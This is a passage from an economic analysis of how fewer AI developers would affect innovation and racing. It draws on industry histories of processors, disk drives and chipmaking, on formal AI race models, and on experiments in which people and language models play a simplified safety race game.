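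Small developers can also make large ones hurry. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI, which then had fewer than 400 employees, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot ten weeks later. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases, although it had already planned that week's release. Releasing a model earlier does not necessarily speed up research. But ChatGPT also prompted Google to move researchers and chips into language models, which probably did speed it up.

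OpenAI and Anthropic were both small once. A cost that stopped new companies from starting in 2026 would have little effect on the pace of AI development in 2027, but it might keep out a company that would have been a leader by 2031. This effect is hard to measure, as it was with the apps that never launched after Europe's data-protection law.

The retreats of Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha in 2024 provide a small test. OpenAI released o1 in the month that Aleph Alpha withdrew, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within six months. The leaders did not visibly slow down, though nobody can know what they would have done if the four had stayed.

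### What the survivors gain and lose

The remaining developers gain customers, and whether they spend the extra revenue on research depends on how many rivals are left. In the simple version of Sutton's model, where developers compete by improving quality, if customers spend a total of 900, each of N developers earns 900/N² before paying for quality and spends 675(N − 1)²/N³ on it.

| Developers | Earnings of each | Quality spending of each | Total quality spending |
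|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 86 | 432 |
| 4 | 56 | 95 | 380 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 169 |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, four or five developers lose money, so that many can stay only while investors cover their losses. As the field shrinks from five to three, total spending falls by 31 percent, but each survivor spends 16 percent more. Progress therefore speeds up if it depends on the strongest company's own effort, and slows down if all research counts equally. Below three developers, both total spending and spending per developer fall. Spending drops to zero with one developer, an extreme result that occurs because customers in the model spend 900 whatever the quality. A real monopolist could still earn more by attracting new customers with a better product.

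The remaining developers also gain staff and chips. Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character.AI and made him a co-lead of Gemini. Developers can get chips even from competitors that stay in business, as Anthropic did by leasing them from SpaceXAI. If two developers were running the same experiments, a merged company could run them once and use the freed chips for something else.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a company without close rivals has less to gain from replacing its own product. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a month and could earn $130 million with a better model. Without rivals, it gains $30 million a month by releasing the model, while a newcomer that took its place would gain the full $130 million. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described an opposite incentive, preemption. If a rival is about to release the same model and would cut the leader's earnings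 to $40 million, the leader gains $90 million a month by releasing it first.

Both forces operated among hard disk makers. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) used data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established makers introduced new products later than newcomers did. In the version published in 2017, he estimated that established makers' reluctance to displace their own products explained at least 57 percent of the gap, even though they had lower innovation costs and strong reasons to preempt rivals.

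This reluctance should be weaker in AI because the expected prize for leading is so large. If the next model could raise the leader's earnings from $100 million to $1 billion, the leader would gain $900 million with no rival and $960 million if a rival threatened to cut its earnings to $40 million. The rival tripled the incentive in the earlier example but adds only 7 percent here. Some developers also expect the best model to help build its successor, which would make the prize even larger. A leader that believes this has a strong reason to keep going after its competitors leave.

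### The inverted U

Economists long disagreed about whether competition helps innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) argued that more competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U.

Their model has two companies in each industry, either level with each other or one step apart. Competition lowers the profits of level companies, which gives each a reason to innovate and get ahead. A company that has fallen behind makes no profit. If it catches up, it earns a share of the profits that level companies make. Tougher competition shrinks that share, so the company that is behind tries less hard to catch up.

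Call the leader's profit π, and let Δ measure competition. Δ is 0.5 when level companies collude perfectly and split π, and 1 when a price war leaves them with nothing. The company behind also catches up by free copying at a rate h. If innovating at a rate n costs n²/2, and companies do not discount the future, they choose these rates:

level company: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

company behind: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

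Competition raises n₀ directly, and n₋₁ falls as n₀ rises. Competition also changes how much time an industry spends in each state. This table uses invented values of π = 0.64 and h = 0.24.

| Competition (Δ) | Rate of each level company | Rate of the company behind | Time with one company ahead | All advances, including catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 63% | 0.886 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 67% | 0.890 |
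| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 77% | 0.857 |

At first, more competition speeds up the level companies enough to raise the total. As competition increases further, a discouraged company is behind most of the time, and the total falls. With these values, the highest and lowest rates differ by less than 4 percent.

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 companies listed in London, grouped into 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 percent. By their estimates, an industry with a 10 percent margin would produce about 36 percent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, so the inverted U in the data was much steeper than in the table.

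Successful innovation can itself reduce competition, which would distort such a comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the opening of the European single market, and found nearly the same curve. The shape also appeared when they used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

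The inverted U does not directly show what happens when a company leaves, because every industry in the model has exactly two companies and only the toughness of competition between them changes. Profit margins are also a poor measure of competition in AI, because a developer that spends heavily on research reports a thin margin however high its prices. The study's more useful finding is that industries whose companies had similar technology innovated more at every level of competition. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to level, so each has a reason to try to pull ahead of the other, and would still have that reason if a developer far behind them both left.

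The model is less realistic about leaders. In it, a company that is one step ahead never innovates, because its rival would automatically copy the previous step and stay one step behind. AI leaders do keep innovating, and a study of computer processors showed that this difference changes the result.

### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95 percent of sales. They measured innovation directly, using each processor's speed on standard tests. They built a model in which the two companies choose prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade, fitted it to the data, and then simulated a market in which AMD had never existed.

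Without AMD, the best processor would have improved 4.2 percent faster, at 0.624 steps a quarter instead of 0.599, where a step is a gain of about 20 percent. Intel alone would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice the $830 million the two companies spent together, but the extra money would have achieved little because research had steeply diminishing returns. Prices would have been 50 percent higher, leaving customers worse off by about $12 billion a year.

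In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel keeps innovating without a rival because its new processors have to compete with the ones it has already sold. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, and people with a working computer would buy another only if it was clearly better. A monopolist could also charge more for the improvement. When the model gave Intel an identical competitor, innovation fell to 0.501 steps a quarter because fierce price competition left too little profit to reward research.

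The result reverses under conditions that seem to fit AI better. If enough first-time buyers arrive, a monopolist can sell to them without improving its product much, and two companies innovate faster than one. Two companies also innovate faster when customers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when each company can copy the other to a moderate degree. In a market with two equal companies, innovation was up to 11 percent faster than under monopoly when copying was at 40 percent of the level estimated for Intel and AMD. With no copying, the company that fell behind eventually gave up, and the leader then put less effort into innovating.

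AI has many new customers, and businesses pay a lot for better models, so losing the last close rival might slow the leader. But people can keep running a published open-weight model after its developer has closed, just as they can keep using an old computer, so a lone leader would still have to offer something better.

Goettler and Gordon also worked out why their results differed from the inverted U. They changed their model so that products did not last and no company could get more than one step ahead. Competition then made level companies try harder and the company behind try less, as in the earlier work by Aghion and colleagues. But the inverted U did not appear, because the leader in their model innovated faster as competition increased. The downward half of the curve may therefore depend on assuming that leaders never innovate. The UK patent data still show the curve, but they cover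 many industries, including brewing and textiles, that differ from AI in other ways.

### Mergers among hard-disk makers

Intel led its industry for almost 50 years. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on such markets, notes that the leading hard-disk maker changed several times in 40 years. The number of disk makers also fell much further than the number of firms in Intel's industry, so the disk industry is a closer match for a shrinking field of AI developers.

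Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, examined how the number of disk makers fell from a dozen to three over 20 years. In their model, companies take turns in random order, choosing whether to invest in lowering their costs, buy a rival, leave the market, or do nothing. Igami and Uetake inferred each company's costs from its market share and estimated the cost of each choice from how often companies made it.

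In the disk industry, a company's incentive to invest rose steeply as the number of companies went from one to three and then mostly levelled off, according to Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft. They explained in the LSE Business Review that a strong company does not care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, while a weak one sees little point in investing because it will probably quit. In the industry's early years, and among its most productive companies, the incentive kept rising with more competitors. AI in 2026 looks more like that early period than the mature disk industry, so a fourth or fifth rival may still increase the leaders' incentive to invest.

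Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides compare simulated histories under different merger rules. The column for innovations per company shows each history's total innovations divided by its average number of companies.

| Merger rule | Average number of companies | Total innovations | Innovations per company | Best technology reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on mergers | 5.80 | 45.45 | 7.8 | 13.62 |
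| No mergers at three or fewer companies | 6.24 | 48.79 | 7.8 | 13.73 |
| No mergers at six or fewer companies | 6.46 | 50.48 | 7.8 | 13.75 |

With no limit on mergers, the industry produced 7 percent fewer innovations than under the rule that stopped mergers at three companies. The whole difference came from having fewer companies, since each one innovated about as often in both cases. The best technology hardly changed, which is what we would expect if the strongest company's own effort set the pace.

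This evidence has a large gap, though. Storage density, the amount of data that fits on a disk's surface, improved throughout the period, and Igami and Uetake treated this as an outside trend that no company's choices could alter. In their model, companies innovate only by lowering their costs relative to that trend. The corresponding trend in AI is the rate at which the best models improve, and the question here is whether that rate would slow.

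The last mergers in the hard disk drive industry, which reduced it from five companies to three in 2011 and 2012, offer a partial check. *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) used data from companies outside the mergers to estimate what the merging companies would otherwise have done. Research spending rose by about 2.5 percentage points as a share of revenue at Seagate and Western Digital, the two companies with suitable data. Patent applications fell by about 44 percent across all three survivors. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models than they otherwise would have, and Western Digital brought out fewer.

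Bennato and colleagues thought the higher spending and fewer patents were more likely to mean that the companies had stopped duplicating one another's work and filing patents just to block rivals than that research had become less productive, since each remaining patent received more citations. Western Digital's results may have been weaker because Chinese regulators made it run its acquired business separately until October 2015, so it had to keep paying for two research teams. On this reading, mergers sped up product development only when the companies could combine their work.

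Studies of drug companies found that mergers reduced innovation on average. One estimated that patents fell by about a third within three years, similar to the drop among disk makers. The two drops are not necessarily the same result, because a lost patent may have been for a duplicate or for a new drug that nobody else was developing. Bennato and her colleagues had some basis for telling the difference because they could look at new products as well as patents.

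AI developers do a lot of similar work, so a merger between two of them could save as much as Seagate's did. But disk makers sold nearly identical products in a market that was about to shrink. In a growing market, a developer that buys a rival may cut costs but also put the rival's researchers on new projects.

### Leading-edge chipmaking

The makers of the most advanced chips were in a position closer to that of AI developers. In the early 2000s, a new factory cost roughly $3 billion, and about two dozen companies could make the latest generation of chips. By 2017 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, expected its factory for 3-nanometre chips to cost about $20 billion. GlobalFoundries, an American rival, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

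New generations of chips kept arriving, but the gaps between them grew from about two years to about three. TSMC began large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. The exits may not have caused this slowdown, because each generation was also physically harder to make. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. When the same progress takes ever more research, a few large research teams may keep up an industry's pace better than many small ones.

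The survivors could also rely on research done by their suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, developed the machines that print the finest patterns and sold them to all three. GlobalFoundries took its own know-how with it when it stopped, but the survivors still had ASML's. Nvidia plays a similar part in AI, since every developer that can buy its chips benefits as they improve. But AI followers can copy a leader in months and for much less money, whereas a chipmaker that falls behind still has to build the expensive factory. AI may therefore keep more followers than chipmaking did, and rising costs alone are less likely to narrow it to three companies.

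Chipmaking also shows how having too few leaders could slow progress. Intel was ahead for decades, but its 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late, and TSMC overtook it. If Intel had been the only company left, the whole frontier would have been delayed. Even with the small chipmakers gone, two large rivals were enough to keep it moving. The equivalent risk for AI is losing one of the five developers with the most compute, but rising costs are least likely to drive those developers out.

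## Do fewer competitors race less?

Most formal models of AI races predict less racing when there are fewer competitors, but the size of the effect depends on which competitor leaves and how much a developer gains by being first. The history of processors, disk drives and chips shows how fast companies improve their products, but not whether having rivals makes them cut corners on safety. Researchers have also had people and language models play simplified AI races, which show how players react to a rival but provide little evidence about the effect of the number of rivals.

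### Skill against safety

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

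A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If all teams are equally careful, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the better odds are worth εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

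s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams reduces safety because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being careless. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, three choose a safety level of 0.67 and five choose 0.4. Enmity and the number of teams, n, matter only through their product, en, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

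### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Developers usually know something about their own ability and their rivals'. If each team knows only its own skill, stronger teams take more precautions:

s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team wins. Its safety depends on Δ, the gap in skill between it and the team in second place:

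s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. It gets 0.2 if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.3, and its payoff would be higher than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

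The table gives the chance of disaster at e = 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill. At μ = 5, it can make up for only a fifth of the largest possible difference.

| What teams know | Maximum skill μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
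| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's skill | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

When skill matters little, extra teams raise the danger regardless of what the teams know. Extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, because only unskilled teams then take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

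Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. At μ = 5, they are also safer knowing only their own skill than knowing everyone's. A leader that knows its rivals' skill cuts safety whenever one of them is close, which happens often. When teams know only their own skill, the winner is unskilled only if every team is, which is rare. Other models give different results on secrecy. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

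AI developers publish test scores and release models every few months, so the case in which everyone's skill is known is probably closest to reality, though companies also have unreleased models. In that case, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so a developer in fifth place could leave without changing it. In the table, extra teams raise the danger only because five random draws of skill are more likely than two to produce a close second.

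Rising costs tend to remove the weakest teams, which doesn't widen the gap between the leaders. With OpenAI and Anthropic close to level, Armstrong and colleagues' formula would give a low level of safety no matter how many smaller developers had left. A merger between the top two could help if the next rival was further behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number.

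Lowering enmity can have a similar effect without any team leaving the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams dislike those donations a fifth as much as they would a disaster. Losing then matters less, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. With five teams at μ = 1 and everyone's skill known, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 49 percent.

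Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate μ or e for real developers. They also assumed that each team makes one choice in a single race, and that every precaution slows it down. A test that also makes a model more reliable for customers would not put a developer at the same disadvantage.

### How long will a developer wait?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to quantify the effect of extra competitors. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer always spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research, chooses what share to spend on research to make its AI models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

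Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, so the developer reaches each new level of capability knowing more about how to control it. But the developer also spends more months running systems that could already cause a catastrophe. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

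Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took one more month. In Gan's model, competing developers accept the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Π is a commercial prize that only one developer wins, and B is the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. κ measures how much a head start helps, since each month's lead over a rival multiplies the odds of beating it by e^κ. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, Π at three times B, and κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

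The case of three developers shows where the formula comes from. Each starts with a one-in-three chance of the 3B prize, so its expected payoff is B from the prize plus its own B, or 2B. Arriving a month earlier raises that chance by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its payoff. Getting paid sooner adds 0.25 percent, so a month's delay costs it 2.75 percent of its payoff.

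In Gan's main version, each of the three developers accounts for a third of the total hazard, so one developer waiting alone removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three waited. A single developer therefore finds a month's delay worthwhile only if the same delay by all three would cut hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

| Developers | What a month's delay costs each one | Cut in hazard needed | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
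|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The needed cut more than doubles as the number of developers rises from two to five, but what each developer loses from a delay barely changes. A fourth or fifth rival makes the prize harder to win, so each month's lead is worth slightly less. The needed cut grows because, with more developers, each one controls a smaller part of the total danger and has less reason to hold back for safety.

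The length of the period changes much less than the research share. Compute doubles every six months regardless of what developers do, and four times as much research compute only doubles the speed of research. A developer that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute therefore arrives about four months later. Four or five developers would use even more of their compute for research, but they have reached the limit of 95 percent.

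Under a common rule, all developers arrive at the same time and their chances of winning the prize don't change. Each then weighs the whole fall in hazard against the 0.25 percent lost by receiving the prize later. With N = 1 the formula also reduces to 0.25 percent, so a single developer would go as slowly as any number of developers bound by a common rule.

### What the percentages depend on

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. He also chose κ to make three developers spend exactly 50 percent of their compute on research, so the three-developer row is an input, and only the changes on either side of it are results.

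The 50 percent research share is plausible, since about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe rises to 79 percent if Gan fits the model to a 75 percent share instead, and falls to 66 percent with a 25 percent share.

The assumed chance of catastrophe matters more. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the cut in hazard that three developers require falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of 5 to 10 percent, though not specifically for a period as fast as the one Gan describes. If the assumed chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three developers choose a 50 percent research share, because they would choose a larger share even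 if a head start didn't help them win the prize.

If we accept the 75 percent scenario, we can compare a developer's exit with other changes to the three-developer race. Each row of this table starts with three developers at 75 percent.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One developer leaves | 53% |
| A head start helps half as much (κ halves) | 49% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its compute on safety research | 54% |
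| One developer almost stops research and the others respond | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 6% |

Losing one of three equal developers helps about as much as several changes that leave all three in business. None of them helps nearly as much as an unrestricted common rule. When developers must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't change how much a developer gains by hurrying.

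The result for two developers depends heavily on how Gan divides the danger. In his main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so when one of three leaves, the other two each account for half of it instead of a third and become more careful. In another version, each developer's AI carries a fixed amount of danger, which disappears if the developer leaves. Developers then require a cut in hazard of 7.5 percent a month when there are two of them, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five.

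In the fixed-danger version, having fewer competitors hardly reduces racing. Each developer behaves the same in a field of two as in a field of five, and on Gan's figures would spend between 25 and 50 percent of its compute on research, far above the 11 percent in the main version. Research per developer falls as the field grows from three to five. The total danger still rises with more developers, because there are more sources of it. The same figures imply a 51 to 60 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers and an 83 to 90 percent chance with five. Gan found numerically that the total danger rose with each extra developer from one to five, but he did not prove this in general.

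The main version probably fits a danger that all leading models share, since the remaining companies would still face it. The fixed version fits accidents that depend on how one company trains and guards its models. A real company's exit would remove some of the risk of these accidents but little of the shared danger.

In Gan's model the developers are identical, so going from three to two removes a leader. His formula for the prize also works when one developer is behind. If two leaders are level and a third developer is a year behind, the follower has a 17 percent chance of the prize, and each leader loses 2.68 percent from a month's delay, up from 2.50 percent without the follower. With a third leader instead, the loss would be 2.75 percent, so a distant follower applies almost as much pressure as an equal one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known skills, the same follower would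 have no effect.

The two models differ because Gan's allows a late arrival to win the prize, for example if customers switch to a later AI model. OpenAI kept its early lead in users and revenue after other companies' AI models had caught up in quality, which suggests that customers switch slowly. But even in Gan's model, the leaders' incentives change only slightly when a follower drops out.

In Gan's model, each developer's compute also does not depend on the number of developers. If one of three left and the other two split its chips, each would have 50 percent more compute. Research at a given capability and research share would then run about 22 percent faster, offsetting part of the slowdown. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed and also find that splitting them among more developers shifts resources towards speed.

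### If developers published everything

Gan finds that developers would slow down to the pace of a common rule if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. They would then share one frontier, so a developer that did more research would bring forward everyone's arrival equally and could not improve its own chance of the prize. It would also raise the danger at every developer. With N developers, each one's research moves both the shared arrival date and the shared hazard by 1/N, so the two effects stay in proportion and the developer chooses the pace a common rule would set.

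The number of developers then stops mattering. The required cut in hazard is 0.25 percent a month whether there are two developers or twenty, and their average research share falls to 0.06 percent. Three developers with separate frontiers but no head start would spend 0.33 percent on research.

In practice, publication is slower and less complete. Gan notes that a delay gives the publisher a head start, and that keeping any research private gives developers a reason to hurry again. At Gan's κ, a six-month delay would still multiply the publisher's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. The best open-weight model trailed by roughly that long in cyber skills in October 2026. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out.

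The model also leaves out who pays for the research. In the earlier example, followers could copy cheaply, so the last leader could not cover the cost of training and had to leave. Gan's model does not include entry or the cost of staying in business, so its developers never face that problem. Publishing everything might therefore slow development partly by making it unprofitable, which would give investors and leading developers a strong reason to oppose it.

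### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when companies choose to deploy an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. If going first brings a large advantage, competitors deploy too early. Otherwise, each may wait and learn from the other's experience without taking the risk itself, and too few companies enter the market.

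In an invented example, two developers have a new kind of AI agent with a 50 percent chance of failing badly. If the agent works, the developer that goes first earns $100 million and the one that follows earns $60 million. If it fails, the first developer loses $80 million, while the other can drop the product and lose nothing. Going first is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80, or $10 million. Waiting for the rival to go first is worth 0.5 × 60, or $30 million, so each developer would rather the other went first.

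If the first developer would instead earn $180 million and the second only $20 million, going first is worth $50 million and waiting is worth $10 million, so both hurry. Choi and colleagues find that a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as the companies' technology becomes more alike. This may matter for frontier developers, which use many of the same methods. Competition can also cause companies to deploy too early when the timing that would maximize their joint profit is best for society.

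The number of competitors affects a developer's incentive to wait differently from its incentive to race. A developer can learn by waiting only if a rival might release first, so it would lose this source of information if its last rival left. It might then test more before release, or release sooner because it could no longer learn by waiting. The choice would depend on how much it could learn from its own tests.

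Google may have waited in this way with LaMDA and then hurried once OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Choi and colleagues' argument is about deployment, and research can continue while a company waits to release a model. Waiting may therefore slow the growth in use, and the harm it causes, more than it slows research.

### Race games with people and language models

Two experiments in 2026 used a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's model, a developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is close, developers as a group do better by being safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent at s = 1.5. But an unsafe developer usually beats a safe one and its rivals copy what works, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent at the same speed. Between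 these two levels, developers end up unsafe although they would all do better if they were all safe. Han and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with more than two developers.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the game online in pairs. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 finished. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe.

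The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered before collecting data. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. The group with a 10 percent maximum risk, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two. The regressions suggest that its members played Unsafe somewhat more often, though a caption in the paper states the opposite.

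A rival's behaviour mattered more, as one unsafe competitor could lead another to follow. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the pattern appeared in every regression that included the rival's last move.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the relationship disappeared or reversed. Position is also hard to separate from earlier choices, because a player who has often played Unsafe will usually be further ahead.

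Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary the number of competitors in their experiment. Only the winner of their game faced the danger, so an unsafe player could not harm its rival, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a losing team also suffers if the winner causes a disaster. Some people might take fewer risks if others would share the harm, but the experiment could not test this.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same kind of game to language models and extended it to as many as five players. In the two-player game, models differed far more from one another than the human groups did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 73 to 83 percent for Google's Gemini models and 56 percent for people.

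The models showed no steady trend as the number of players increased. Both models in this table are from OpenAI, and each played against copies of itself.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. This pattern reversed when the researchers told it to act as a company willing to take large risks. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in any position.

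Such games may not show how a model would act if it understood its situation. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules before interpreting the choices. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not run the full test on the OpenAI models in the table.

The payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone played Safe, each player would earn 1 point a round in a two-player game, a third of a point with three players and nothing with four. With five, each would lose 0.2 points a round. Any effect of an extra rival was therefore mixed with the effect of a lower reward for safety, and Pham and colleagues did not claim to have separated them. To isolate the effect of the number of rivals, an experiment would need to keep the reward for safety the same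 as players were added.

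## Do higher costs make the remaining developers more careful?

A rise in costs can leave the surviving developers with less compute or with more. Suppose five developers can each afford 100 units of compute. If the price rises by 25 percent, each can afford only 80. If one then closes and the other four use the revenue from its customers to buy its 80 units, each has 100 again and one fewer rival. Whether the four become more careful depends on how developers divide their compute as the amount changes, and on how rivals affect that choice.

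### When compute costs everyone more

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at the same price and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 19 means a 19 in 20 chance of avoiding one. A and B set how productive the compute is, and α and β set how quickly the results improve as a developer buys more. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. If θ is 2, a 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 percent. θ can be negative if only safe products perform well, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars.

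Each developer's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, a disaster at any developer destroys the prize and causes every developer an additional loss.

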